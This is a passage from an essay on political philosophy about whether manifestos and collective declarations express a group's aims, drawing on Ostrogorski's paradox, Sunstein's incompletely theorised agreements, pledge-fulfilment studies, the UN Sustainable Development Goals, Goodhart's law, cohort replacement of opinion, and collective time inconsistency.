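| Ella | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y | X |

Party X wins by three votes to two, although on every issue three of the five voters prefer party Y's policy. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, after the Russian scholar Moisei Ostrogorski, who criticised parties for bundling issues together. As with the three ministers and the dam, each majority is a different group of people. Nobody knows how often this happens in real elections, but because it can happen, an election result alone is poor evidence that a majority supports any particular sentence in the winner's programme.

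The first premise therefore seems right about nearly all manifestos, though a small group could be an exception. If all fifty members of a commune drafted and signed a statement of aims this morning, it would represent all of them and be up to date.

### Faster growth or lower emissions

Suppose the commune's statement, or a country's, endorses prosperity and a clean environment. Ministers must choose between two plans. Plan A would give 3% growth a year and cut emissions by 1% a year, and plan B would give 1% growth and cut emissions by 4%. After ten years, plan A would leave the economy about 34% larger and emissions about 10% lower. Plan B would leave the economy about 10% larger and emissions about 34% lower.

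Like "good pensions and good schools", the statement gives no reason to prefer one plan to the other. To choose, we need to know how many points of yearly growth someone would give up for one more point of yearly emissions cuts. If we call that number v, plan A scores 3 + v and plan B scores 1 + 4v, so B is better whenever v is more than two-thirds. A minister who would give up half a point of growth should therefore choose A, by 3.5 to 3, while a colleague who would give up a whole point should choose B, by 5 to 4.

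A party can include priorities in its manifesto. It could promise to cut emissions by at least 3% a year and, within that limit, to grow the economy as fast as possible, in which case it would have to choose plan B. The Dutch parties that submit detailed tax plans before elections commit to some fairly precise trade-offs between income groups. So the second premise is true of most manifestos but not all. But strict rules like the one on emissions are often too crude to capture what a party wants. If a plan offered 5% growth and a 2.9% cut in emissions, the party would probably drop its rule.

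Most programmes contain few such rules. According to NL Times' *Political parties promising a lot, but not solving persistent problems* (2023), a Dutch government research office found that ten parties all promised good care for everyone without choosing which care might have to be cut.

### Why vague words get signed

Leaving priorities out may be the only way to get a text agreed. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement incompletely theorised when people accept it without agreeing on the theory behind it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) is mainly about courts, where judges who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on who should win a case and on a modest reason for it. If they get stuck on an abstract question, they move to a more particular one. In one of Sunstein's examples, people agree to protect endangered species although some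 care about nature for its own sake, some about stable ecosystems and some about undiscovered medicines.

Manifestos usually rely on agreement about abstract principles among people who may disagree about particular cases. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) considers agreements on abstractions such as freedom of speech or equality under the law crucial to making constitutions. People can all endorse free speech even if they would disagree about whether it protects a racist pamphlet.

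Two ministers who choose plan B have made a choice, even if one wants to protect the climate and the other wants to reduce oil imports. Ministers who agree only on "prosperity and a clean environment" have not yet made one. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that in the 1940s people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. The lack of agreed reasons did no harm when everyone condemned torture, but it left them little basis for deciding what to do when one right conflicted with another.

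If the older citizen, the parent and the saver in the windfall country had also tried to agree on a ranking of the three uses of the money, their joint campaign for "security" could have ended. Only one of them could have got the ranking she wanted, and the other two might have left. Because the word is vague, they can argue about the money later, perhaps when they know more about next year's finances.

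People usually have that argument over particular decisions. A council that allows a factory to open if it fits a better filter trades some jobs or profits for cleaner air, and its members needn't agree on a general rate of exchange between them. Agreement on particulars, as Sunstein describes it, can therefore settle a trade-off that a manifesto leaves open, but only for that factory, since the next permit may imply a quite different rate.

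Politicians can also use vague language to avoid blame. Thomson and Schneider (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, report that election programmes are vaguer in countries more exposed to the world economy, where governments have less control over the results of their policies. In their experiments, politicians lost less support for breaking a vague pledge than for breaking a precise one. A vague sentence may therefore come from one leader who knows exactly what she wants but would rather not be held to it, and not from a compromise between people with different priorities.

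### Is Congress a "they" or an "it"?

If people can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it, it isn't obvious whose intention the sentence expresses. Lawyers have argued about this for a century, because judges often interpret unclear laws by asking what the legislature intended. Suppose a parliament of 200 members votes for a heating grant for "families with children", and a foster carer applies for it. Sixty members had assumed the law would cover foster carers, fifty had assumed it wouldn't, and ninety had never thought about it.

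The American political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that in such cases there is no legislative intent to find. In the words of his title, Congress is a "they", not an "it". Each member has her own reasons for her vote, and there is no good way to combine them. He also drew on work that followed Arrow's theorem. If majority preferences cycle, a judge who reads a collective purpose into the winning bill may be attributing to the whole assembly a result that depended on whoever set the agenda.

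Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds this scepticism among legal scholars who disagree about almost everything else, including those who stick closely to a law's wording and those who look for its purpose. They think a large assembly has no actual intention about most of the hard questions that reach the courts.

The strongest defence of legislative intent is *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), by Richard Ekins, a legal philosopher at Oxford. Ekins accepts that we shouldn't count legislators' private assumptions, but denies that a legislature's intention is the sum of them. On his account, the members share a standing intention to use their procedures to change the law together when there is good reason to. Each bill presents all of them with a plan, which becomes the legislature's plan when a majority votes for it. Those who voted against the bill still share in the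 procedure, much as the losers of the swimming pool referendum share a way of deciding with the winners.

For the heating grant, Ekins would have the judge study the plan that was open to every member. If the bill defined a family by who lives in the house, and its sponsors defended it as help with the cost of heating a home with children in it, the legislature intended to include foster carers, even though only sixty members had thought of them. This seems a better account of what members do when they vote than Shepsle's, since a member who supports a long bill is usually voting for the bill and not for her own guesses about it. It also helps with cycles, because the legislature still adopted this bill even if a different one might have won.

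Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees with the sceptics that legislative intent is a fiction, but thinks their usual explanation relies on too simple an idea of shared agency. In his view, it is a fiction because Congress lacks the structure of delegation that a corporation has. A company's directors can authorise a manager to fill the gaps in their plan. A party can similarly authorise its leader to settle what its manifesto means, but the 193 governments that sign a UN declaration have nobody with that authority.

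In *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, the American legal scholar Victoria Nourse dismisses the usual objection to group intent as "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups like Congress plainly act and make decisions, and that looking for their intent means looking for the meaning of those decisions in their legislative context, not for an imaginary mind.

Even if Ekins and Nourse are right, a collective text can express only as much of an intention as its authors put into the plan. A legislature decides something definite when it votes for a carbon tax of 50 a tonne. But a preamble about prosperity and a clean environment doesn't distinguish plan A from plan B, and legislative history can clarify which was meant only if the members discussed the choice.

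### Counting sentences

Political scientists have been measuring the contents of manifestos for decades. The best-known effort, the Manifesto Project, covers elections in more than fifty countries since 1945. Its coders divide a party's manifesto into short statements that each make one point, then assign each statement to one of 56 main categories, such as "economic growth" or "environmental protection". A party's score in a category is the percentage of the manifesto's statements assigned to it. If 80 of 1,000 statements are about protecting the environment, the score is 8%. To place parties from left to right, the project adds up the scores for 13 categories associated with the right and subtracts the scores for 13 associated with the left.

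Coders often disagree about where a statement belongs. A promise to insulate school buildings could count as education, the environment or public spending. In 2012 Slava Mikhaylov, Michael Laver and Kenneth Benoit asked trained coders to reclassify sample manifestos and compared the results with the project's own. They found serious misclassification, which also affected the left-right scores, and recommended a much simpler coding scheme. Nearly every programme in the data had only one coder, so small differences between two parties may reflect differences between their coders.

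More accurate coding wouldn't reveal trade-offs, because the scores measure emphasis. A party might devote 12% of its programme to the environment and 6% to growth because its environmental plans are complicated, and it could still choose growth when the two conflict. Researchers have tried to address this by checking whether governments later spend more in the areas their programmes emphasised.

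### Counting kept promises

A different approach is to list a party's promises and see whether the party kept them. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, did this for more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to a specific action or outcome that researchers could later check, so "We support fair treatment for all" didn't qualify.

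In the 2016 manuscript of the article, which covers slightly fewer campaigns, Thomson and colleagues report two tests of how reliable these judgements were. Nine researchers read part of a Canadian Conservative manifesto from 2008 and found 99 pledges between them, but on average any two of them agreed on only 74% of the pledges. Agreement was much higher on whether a party had kept its word. When seven researchers examined the same evidence on 40 pledges, each pair gave the same verdict 93% of the time.

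Parties that went on to govern kept 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges at least partly, or 59%. In Britain, where a single party governed each time, the figure was 86%. Parties in coalitions kept a smaller share, as one would expect, since they have to bargain with partners who made different promises. Those that held the prime minister's post did better than their partners. In 31 of the 33 countries in a survey the paper cites, more people disagreed than agreed that politicians try to keep their promises, so most voters seem too cynical.

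The 59% needs some discounting. A tax cut from 25% to 23% counts as partly keeping a promise to cut the rate to 20%. Governments also kept 89% of pledges to leave things as they were, and without those the overall figure falls to about 56%. In Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges came true, sometimes because the governing parties had promised the same thing. A kept promise therefore isn't always evidence that the promise caused the policy.

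Newer figures from Canada show how much keeping promises depends on time in office. Justin Trudeau's first government kept 92.2% of its 353 promises at least partly, according to the Canadian magazine Policy Options. The share fell to nearly 52% of 343 promises under his second government, mainly because he called an early election after less than two years. Université Laval's *Carney Polimeter* (2026) reports that a year after the 2025 election, Mark Carney's government had kept 9% of its 440 promises, wholly or in part, and broken 3%, with most still pending. In Quebec, the governing party kept 80% of its promises in its first term and 65% in its second by the spring of 2026, but Policy Options concludes that this record wasn't enough to keep the public's trust.

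These numbers support a good reply to the snapshot argument, which is that manifestos guide what governments do and parties write new ones for every election. Voters also enforce manifestos to some extent. Thomson and Schneider find that governing parties that keep fewer promises tend to lose more votes. They also find that in a survey experiment in the United States, people punished a politician for breaking a clear promise even after reading about the international constraints that had made it hard to keep.

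This reply should convince anyone who thinks manifestos are just decoration, but it doesn't answer the second premise, because the researchers leave out vague aims and give each remaining pledge equal weight. A government could keep eight small promises, break the two that mattered most to its voters and still score 80%. Promises also conflict, and parties rarely state in their manifestos which should take priority. Before the 2022 election, the Australian Labor Party promised to keep a planned tax cut that mainly benefited high earners. In January 2024, as living costs rose, it roughly halved the cut for high earners and gave the money to people on lower incomes. Its supporters could see that Labor stood for both tax relief and help for struggling families, but they couldn't have learned from the pledge which would take priority.

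### Seventeen goals and 193 governments

The most ambitious manifesto now in force is probably the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, a United Nations declaration with 17 Sustainable Development Goals, divided into 169 more specific targets. The goals include ending poverty and hunger, achieving gender equality, promoting economic growth and acting on climate change.

Governments agreed to write the goals at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in 2012. The UN set up a working group with 30 seats, but so many countries wanted to join that 70 of them shared the seats in small teams. Canada, Israel and the United States shared one seat. The group met 13 times between March 2013 and July 2014 and proposed the 17 goals. All member states then negotiated the wider declaration in 2015. They kept the same numbers of goals and targets, partly because they feared that reopening the list would undo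 the agreement on it. The General Assembly adopted the result that September. All 193 members supported it, according to Global News' *U.S. rejects 2030 UN goals on ending poverty, tackling climate change*.

The UN also asked the public for its priorities in an open survey called MY World, in which nearly ten million people chose six from a list of sixteen. A good education came first and action on climate change came last. The respondents weren't a representative sample, so we shouldn't read much into the order, but each had to leave out ten items. The governments instead gave both education and climate change a goal and declared all 17 goals "integrated and indivisible", which sounds like a refusal to rank them.

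The wording shows how the negotiators, who knew where they disagreed, reached agreement. They promised to sustain economic growth "in accordance with national circumstances". Governments that had argued for decades about abortion and contraception promised access to reproductive health and reproductive rights "as agreed" at two conferences in the 1990s, so nobody had to accept anything new. They described the targets as global aspirations and left each government to set its own national targets. These are examples of what Sunstein calls agreements on abstract formulations.

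Many of the targets are nevertheless precise enough to check. According to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), 139 of them have enough data to show a trend:

| Progress | Share of the 139 targets |
|---|---|
| On track or making moderate progress | 36% |
| Moving too slowly | 49% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% |

None of the targets for gender equality is on track. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network linked to the UN, uses a stricter test and expects the world to achieve only 16% of all the targets by the deadline (Daily Tribune, *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong*, 2026). The figures don't conflict, because the world can make moderate progress on a target and still miss the deadline.

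The UN reports that since 2015 nearly a billion people have gained access to safely managed drinking water, and that electricity now reaches 92% of the world's population. Greenhouse gas emissions have also reached a record high. The new electricity connections may explain very little of that, since a third of the electricity comes from renewable sources and newly connected households tend to use little. But a poor country deciding whether to build a coal power station may have to choose between more electricity and lower emissions, and its ministers could cite the goals on energy and growth in favour of the station and the goal on climate against it.

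The goals have given governments, charities and statisticians a common list to work from. The UN lacked data for half of its indicators when the goals were new, and now it has some for nearly all of them. It is harder to say how much of the progress the goals caused. Internet access, for example, rose from 40% to 74% of the population, but it would surely have risen a long way without the goals.

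### "Lost at the ballot box"

On 4 March 2025 the United States withdrew its support for the goals of the 2030 Agenda. The General Assembly was voting on an otherwise harmless resolution that created an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence and reaffirmed the Agenda. *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena* (Besheer, 2025) quotes the American representative, Edward Heartney, as saying that his country "rejects and denounces" the goals and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course. The resolution passed by 162 votes to 3, with Argentina and Israel joining the United States in opposition (United Nations, *General Assembly Holds 58th Plenary Meeting*).

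The American government gave two reasons in its statement, which SDSN quotes. It said that the agenda promotes "soft global governance" at the expense of national sovereignty, and that such projects had "lost at the ballot box". In a similar statement about women's rights, reproduced by iKNOW Politics, the government said it had a clear mandate from the American people to focus on their own interests. Later in 2025, in an *Explanation of vote* to the UN's disarmament committee, it rejected all references to the goals, including those in resolutions about weapons.

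The government was entitled to change the state's position, just as Barack Obama's had been entitled to adopt it ten years earlier. But its second reason was a claim about what Americans want, and the evidence for it is thin. Donald Trump won the 2024 election with just under half of the votes, and the ballot paper didn't mention the goals. As Ostrogorski's paradox shows, even a landslide wouldn't show what a majority thought about any one item. The same objection applies to Obama, who committed the United States to the goals without asking voters about them. Both governments declared an aim for the state and attributed it to the society.

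Most other governments continued to reaffirm the goals. In July 2025 ministers adopted a declaration supporting the agenda by 154 votes to 2, with Israel and the United States voting against (United Nations, 2025). Official development aid fell by a record 23% that year. The United States, which closed its main aid agency in 2025, accounted for part of the fall, but several governments that voted for the declaration also cut their aid budgets. They could support the declaration without spending anything, but funding the goals would have left less money for other things.

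### When a number stands in for the aim

Replacing vague aims with numbers can make them more useful. The targets that governments set in 2015 included yearly growth of at least 7% in gross domestic product, or GDP, for the world's least developed countries. GDP is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. A government that cared only about GDP could easily choose between the plans for growth and emissions. It would choose plan A, even if emissions were rising by 10% a year.

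A numerical target can turn a list into an objective, but it may be one that nobody had. Simon Kuznets, the economist who prepared the first official estimates of American national income in 1934, warned Congress that one could hardly infer a nation's welfare from them. GDP leaves out most unpaid work, and it doesn't record who gets the income or what production does to the air. Suppose two neighbours who each look after their own children start looking after each other's instead, and each pays the other 20,000 a year. If both declare the income, GDP rises by 40,000, though there is no more childcare than before.

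This is a small flaw as long as nobody is trying to exploit it. Countries with higher GDP per person generally have healthier and better-educated people, so GDP is a reasonable rough guide. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that such statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. He was writing about the money supply, which central banks had hoped to use to steer the economy. Goodhart's law now usually means, more broadly, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

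Officials can meet a target without achieving its purpose, even if nobody is dishonest. Ministers who had to raise GDP by 7% whatever happened could subsidise the neighbours' arrangement, which would hit the target without making anyone more prosperous. English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients waited in queues of ambulances outside, because the clock didn't start until they came through the door. Officials can also invent the numbers. Chinese officials' careers had long depended partly on growth, and in 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local governments there had faked economic data for several years.

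Targets can still do more good than harm. Waiting times in English emergency departments did fall, and a government with no targets can fail without anyone noticing. Targets are riskiest where people can improve the number more easily than achieve the aim, and where nobody checks the results by other means.

Another of the UN's 2015 targets was to develop measures of progress to complement GDP by 2030. In the Pact for the Future of 2024, member states asked for a group of independent experts to recommend a limited number of indicators. The Secretary-General appointed the group in 2025, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. A set of separate indicators for health, income, inequality and the environment would be harder to game than GDP, since an official who improved one by damaging another would be easy to catch. But ministers choosing between two plans would have to decide for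 themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

Combining the indicators into one index would mean fixing how much each one counts. The UN already publishes an index of this kind, the Human Development Index, which multiplies scores for health, education and income and takes the cube root. On paper, the formula gives all three the same importance, but the trade-offs it implies can be startling. Suppose a very poor country has an education score of 0.5, a life expectancy of 46 and an average income of 376 dollars a year. If life expectancy fell to 44 and average income rose to 429 dollars, the index would rise slightly, from 0.342 to 0.344, so an extra 53 dollars a year would more than offset the loss of two years of life expectancy. The economist Martin Ravallion drew attention to this problem after the UN changed the formula in 2010, and he suspected that most people who used the index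 hadn't noticed it.

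## How collective aims change over time

According to the third premise of the snapshot argument, people's aims change after they have written them down. When a poll shows rising support for an aim, we can't tell from it what kind of change has happened. Young members may have replaced old ones who died, or the same people may have changed their minds. People may also keep the old words but mean something else by them. A group can even reverse its plans although every member still wants what she always wanted.

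### Replacement without persuasion

Suppose that 30% of an older generation and 70% of a younger one want to end coal mining, and that nobody changes their mind. When the younger generation makes up a quarter of adults, support is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70%, or 40%. When it makes up three quarters, support is 60%. The country has gone from a majority against the aim to a majority for it only because the younger generation's share of adults has grown.

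A society's opinions can change through what sociologists call cohort replacement, in which people born later take the place of those born earlier. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, looked for this in the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since 1981. They used two models to predict answers to 56 questions in eight countries, including Argentina, Japan, Sweden and the United States. One model used only a person's year of birth, as if opinions were fixed in youth. The other also let each cohort's average opinion change over the years. If the simpler model explained nearly as much as the fuller one, replacement could account for most of the trend.

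Most opinions hardly changed over four decades. Views on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed most consistently across the countries studied, and year of birth alone explained much of that change. When whole cohorts changed their opinions, it was often about their confidence in institutions. For example, Argentines' confidence in their courts changed around the time of the trials of the military dictatorship, and Japanese confidence in the armed forces changed as the country restructured them.

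Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also asked 802 people how hard others in their country would find it to discuss each question. Opinions on the harder topics, such as abortion and suicide, tended to change more through generational replacement. This may be because people who avoid a subject have few chances to persuade one another about it, but the tendency was modest and the survey can't establish the reason.

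Most opinions were stable, which counts against the snapshot argument. A document that recorded average opinion in 1981 would still have been roughly right about many subjects in 2020. But the survey covered each subject separately, so it may not have detected changes in how people traded one thing off against another. For example, people could have continued to value both work and leisure while becoming willing to give up much more of one for the other.

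### People who change their minds

American attitudes to gay people are a well-known case of many adults changing their minds. In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) used national survey answers from 39,772 people. The share who thought sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018.

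To separate the sources of the change, they estimated two slopes. The first was how much acceptance rose with each later birth year among people surveyed at the same time, and the second was how much it rose with each passing year among people born at the same time. They multiplied the first slope by the change in respondents' average birth year to get the contribution of replacement. For instance, if each later birth year added half a point, and the average respondent of 2018 was born 40 years after the average respondent of 1973, replacement would have added 20 points. They multiplied the second slope by the number of years between the surveys to get the change within cohorts.

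| Period | Change within cohorts | Change from replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

Over the whole period, change within cohorts accounted for 57.9% of the rise, and the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones accounted for 37.0%. The shares don't add up to 100% because the method is approximate. Between 1973 and 1991, overall opinion barely changed because more accepting young people were replacing their elders about as fast as existing cohorts were becoming less accepting. After 2002, people changing their views accounted for nearly four fifths of the rise.

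The question was about sex rather than marriage because the survey didn't cover marriage until the late 1980s. The sociologist Dawn Baunach studied opinions on marriage and also found that replacement explained only about a third of the change.

These surveys sample different people each time, so even a shift within a cohort doesn't directly prove that anyone changed their mind. Comparing age groups is even riskier. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021), a study that instead questioned the same people three times, reports that support for same-sex marriage among Americans aged 18 to 34 rose from 47% in 2006 to 71% in 2014. But about half of the people in that age group in 2014 had been too young to belong to it in 2006. In New Zealand, *Sexual prejudice declined across generational cohorts and genders* reports that sexual prejudice fell between 2014 and 2024 among both older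 and younger generations, which generational replacement can't explain.

Kranjac and Wagmiller seem to disagree with Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, who give cohort replacement the larger role in changing views of homosexuality. Part of the difference is that they measured different things. Kranjac and Wagmiller divided up the rise in the national average, while Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey asked how well year of birth predicts a person's answer. People born in 1990 appear only in recent surveys, taken after older people had also become more accepting, so their year of birth can predict their answers well for reasons unrelated to their generation. Even so, the birth-year model for the United States explained only about two thirds as much as the fuller model, and Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey accept that changes within cohorts were important there.

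A group's stated aims can lag behind such changes because, on Gilbert's account, a joint commitment can outlast every member's support for it. They can also run ahead of a change that later stalls. In *Sexual morality*, Allen Downey notes that American opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 percentage points in 30 years but has risen slightly since 2020.

### "Equality" from 1868 to 2023

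American opinion probably changed partly because campaigners and the press began to treat gay rights as a question of equality rather than of religious morality. Americans had declared equality as an aim long before. In 1868 they added to their constitution a promise that no state would deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". That wording has not changed, but the Supreme Court has applied it differently over time. The Court decided in 1896 that separate railway carriages for black and white passengers were compatible with the promise, and in 1954 that separate schools were not. In 1971 it began to strike down laws that treated women worse than men, and in 2015 it required every state to allow same-sex couples to marry.

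The Scottish philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a name to words like this in 1956. An essentially contested concept is one whose proper use people can dispute endlessly without any of them being confused. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. Such a concept has several features:

- To apply it to something is to praise it.
- The achievement it praises has several parts, and people can reasonably disagree about which parts are most important.
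- Nobody can foresee how new circumstances will change what counts.
- Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

Gallie imagined a sport in which the champions are the team that plays best rather than the one that wins most often. One team's supporters care most about speed and another's about accuracy. No score could settle which team plays best, but each side can give reasons, and sometimes a fan changes sides because of them.

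Gallie argued that rivals share a concept if they look back to the same admired example and claim to be continuing it. By that test, the two sets of supporters can disagree about who the "champions" are without meaning different things by the word. American judges treat the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation as such an example. When the Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, judges on both sides cited it. The majority read it as forbidding the state to classify people by race, while the dissenters read it as forbidding the state to leave one race in an inferior position.

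The judges share the aim of equality but interpret it in two ways, and a university can't follow both when it chooses its students. A country can therefore reaffirm the same declared aim for 150 years and pursue quite different objectives under it.

### The dead, the living and the judges

Thomas Jefferson thought that each generation should decide for itself. On that view, people today aren't bound by what "equal protection" meant to voters in 1868, or even by the fact that those voters adopted it. In a letter to James Madison in 1789 he wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", which means that they may use it but not bind their successors. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law, constitution and public debt should expire after that time. He didn't think a right to repeal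 old laws was enough, because factions and unrepresentative assemblies could prevent a majority from using it.

Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living can fairly inherit a debt that paid for those improvements, such as the debt from winning independence. He also feared that property would lose its value whenever the laws protecting it were about to lapse, and thought that people who leave a law in place tacitly consent to it. Another difficulty with Jefferson's calculation is that people are born and die every day, so there is no date on which one generation hands the country over to the next.

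American lawyers still disagree about how to interpret a constitution long after it was written. Originalists hold that a clause keeps the meaning it had for the public when the states ratified it. Their best argument is that the voters of the time, or their representatives, consented to the words with that meaning, through a procedure that required very wide agreement. If judges can give the words a new meaning, a few unelected lawyers can change the country's basic law without a vote.

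Originalists do not have to accept every practice that people in 1868 expected the Fourteenth Amendment to allow. If "equal protection" then meant that no state could make one class of citizens inferior, a judge could conclude that segregated schools had always violated it, even though many of the amendment's supporters sent their own children to such schools.

Living constitutionalists hold that the meaning of a clause can develop as courts apply it to new cases. The legal scholar David Strauss gives perhaps the best argument for this view. He argues that formal amendment is too difficult to keep the US Constitution up to date. Any thirteen states can block an amendment, even if they have less than 5% of the population, and the most recent amendment, ratified in 1992, was proposed in 1789. Judges who build on precedent, as English judges did for centuries in developing the common law, change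 the law slowly and have to justify each step. Strauss thinks precedent restrains judges more than history does, because evidence of what people meant in 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment was ratified, is often too thin to decide a case.

Jefferson's principle doesn't clearly favour either side. He would have objected to government by the voters of 1868, because they are all dead, but he wanted a living majority, not a court, to replace them.

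The two theories also help with different questions about a society's aims. To find out what Americans declared in 1868, we need something like the originalists' method of looking for what the words meant at the time. The precedents that living constitutionalists study are better evidence of the aim that American courts now enforce. To find out how many Americans share either aim, we would have to ask them.

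### A group that changes its mind when no member does

Pia and Ivo jointly own a wood. They can fell it on a certain date, which would give each of them 10 units of benefit, or leave it for another year, which would give each of them 12.5. Pia is patient, with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, so she values a benefit a year away at 90% of the same benefit today. Ivo's discount factor is 0.5. They agree to choose whatever gives the higher average of their two valuations. They discuss the wood ten years in advance and again when the date arrives:

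| | Pia | Ivo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years ahead: fell on the date | 3.49 | 0.010 | 1.75 |
| Ten years ahead: wait the extra year | 3.92 | 0.006 | 1.96 |
| On the date: fell now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On the date: wait the extra year | 11.25 | 6.25 | 8.75 |

Ten years before the date, Pia and Ivo plan to wait, but when it arrives they fell the trees. Both times, Pia wanted to wait and Ivo wanted to fell them. Ivo gives almost no weight to the distant future, so ten years ahead his objection is tiny and Pia's preference decides. As the date approaches, his objection grows much faster than her preference for waiting. Under their rule, the plan to wait still holds two years before the date but has failed by one year before.

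*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows that a group is present-biased, meaning impatient about the near future but patient about the distant future, whenever its members have different discount factors and it maximises a weighted sum of their valuations that gives some weight to more than one of those factors. In a large society whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t) of its value today. Delaying the benefit from this year to next therefore reduces its value by half, while delaying it from the tenth year to the eleventh reduces its value by only a twelfth. Psychologists have often found present bias in individuals and treated it as weakness of will, but here it comes from combining the valuations of people who have no such weakness. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016)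 extends the result to some groups whose members are not perfectly consistent over time themselves.

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), the published version of the paper, proves that no rule Pia and Ivo could adopt meets three requirements: that the group follow its members whenever they all agree, that it be time consistent, and that no single member dictate the result. The reason is easiest to see for rules that give each year's benefit a value and add the values up. To follow the members whenever they agree, such a rule has to be a weighted sum of their valuations, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. To be time consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense, it has to use a single discount factor for every year. A weighted sum of 0.9^t and 0.5^t behaves like the powers of a single number only if all the weight goes to Pia or all of it to Ivo. Majority voting does not solve the problem either, because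 votes on plans that stretch over many years tend to run in cycles.

Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment in which they assigned people different discount factors and asked other people, acting as planners, to choose payments for them. Three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent. About a third only maximised the total, while the rest also tried to avoid inequality.

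The main reply, Millner and Heal's *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018), accepts the mathematics but argues that Jackson and Yariv have combined two requirements under one name. A group is time consistent, in the ordinary sense, if it later sticks to the plan it now thinks best. It is time invariant if it judges the future by the same standard at every date. Pia and Ivo's rule is time invariant because they start each discussion with equal weights, and this invariance makes it time inconsistent.

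They could keep their plan if they multiplied each person's weight by his or her discount factor every year. After one year, Pia would have about 64% of the weight. After ten years, she would have 99.7% and Ivo 0.3%. Millner and Heal show that this is equivalent to keeping the weights equal and counting everything each person has enjoyed since the beginning, as well as what is still to come.

One argument that a planner should take account of the past uses a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and get half each. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who ignores the past would see two sisters with equal claims and unequal savings, and would take money from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would find that unfair. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) gives a related result that when someone acts for several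 people with different discount factors, strategies that ignore the past can't always achieve the highest total welfare.

Millner and Heal also dispute the laboratory evidence. The planners made one-off choices, such as between 105 now and 160 later, and then the same choice with both payments moved further into the future. Testing whether people stick to their plans would require asking them again after time has passed.

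*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) seems right that a fixed group can be consistent without a dictator, at least if it remembers what each member has already had. The paper adds that Jackson and Yariv assume everyone must consume the same thing at the same time. If Ivo could take more of the money early and Pia more of it late, as many couples and business partners do, they would have less to quarrel about.

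A country's citizens all live with the same climate and the same dams, and the population changes over time. Millner and Heal give the example of a nation that discovers oil. Each generation contains some people who want to spend the money quickly and others who want to save it for their descendants. Each generation also weighs these opinions afresh, because nobody now alive owes the others anything for what happened a century ago. Even if the proportions of spenders and savers never changed, the country could keep planning to leave the oil in the ground later, then decide to pump it when that time came.

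Winning the vote may therefore not be enough for the savers in the windfall country. If parliament puts the 10 billion into a reserve fund and promises not to touch it for twenty years, a majority may later break the promise even though nobody has changed their opinion. Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups which share power will reverse their decisions over time unless they have ways to bind themselves. A constitutional limit on withdrawals would be one way, but Jefferson thought the living should not impose such limits on their successors.

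### Aims that people find along the way

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that public officials usually don't know what they want at a given time, and that it would be a mistake to wait until they did. He described an official who has to move tenants out of buildings due for demolition. The official wants to empty the buildings fairly soon, find the tenants decent homes, avoid friction in the neighbourhoods they move to and rely on persuasion rather than force. To rank complete plans in advance, he would need to know how much of one aim to give up for more of another, in every possible combination.

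Lindblom thought that nobody has such a ranking. The official can only compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. Suppose one plan would empty the buildings two months sooner but put thirty families in worse flats. When he decides whether that is worth it, he chooses both a policy and, at least in this case, how to value speed against housing. Officials who disagree about values can still agree on a policy, as Sunstein's judges agree on a verdict, and Lindblom regarded such agreement as the only practical test of whether the policy was good.

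In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that describing what they called a wicked problem means picking a solution to it. Poverty is one of their examples. If we think that poor people lack money, the problem is their low income. If we think they lack skills, the problem is poor schooling, and if we suspect that ill health keeps them from learning, the problem is poor health care. Mathematicians and chess players can tell when they have finished a problem, but planners stop working on a wicked problem when they run out of time or money. Planners also can't experiment freely, because removing a motorway wouldn't undo its effects on the people who lived beside it.

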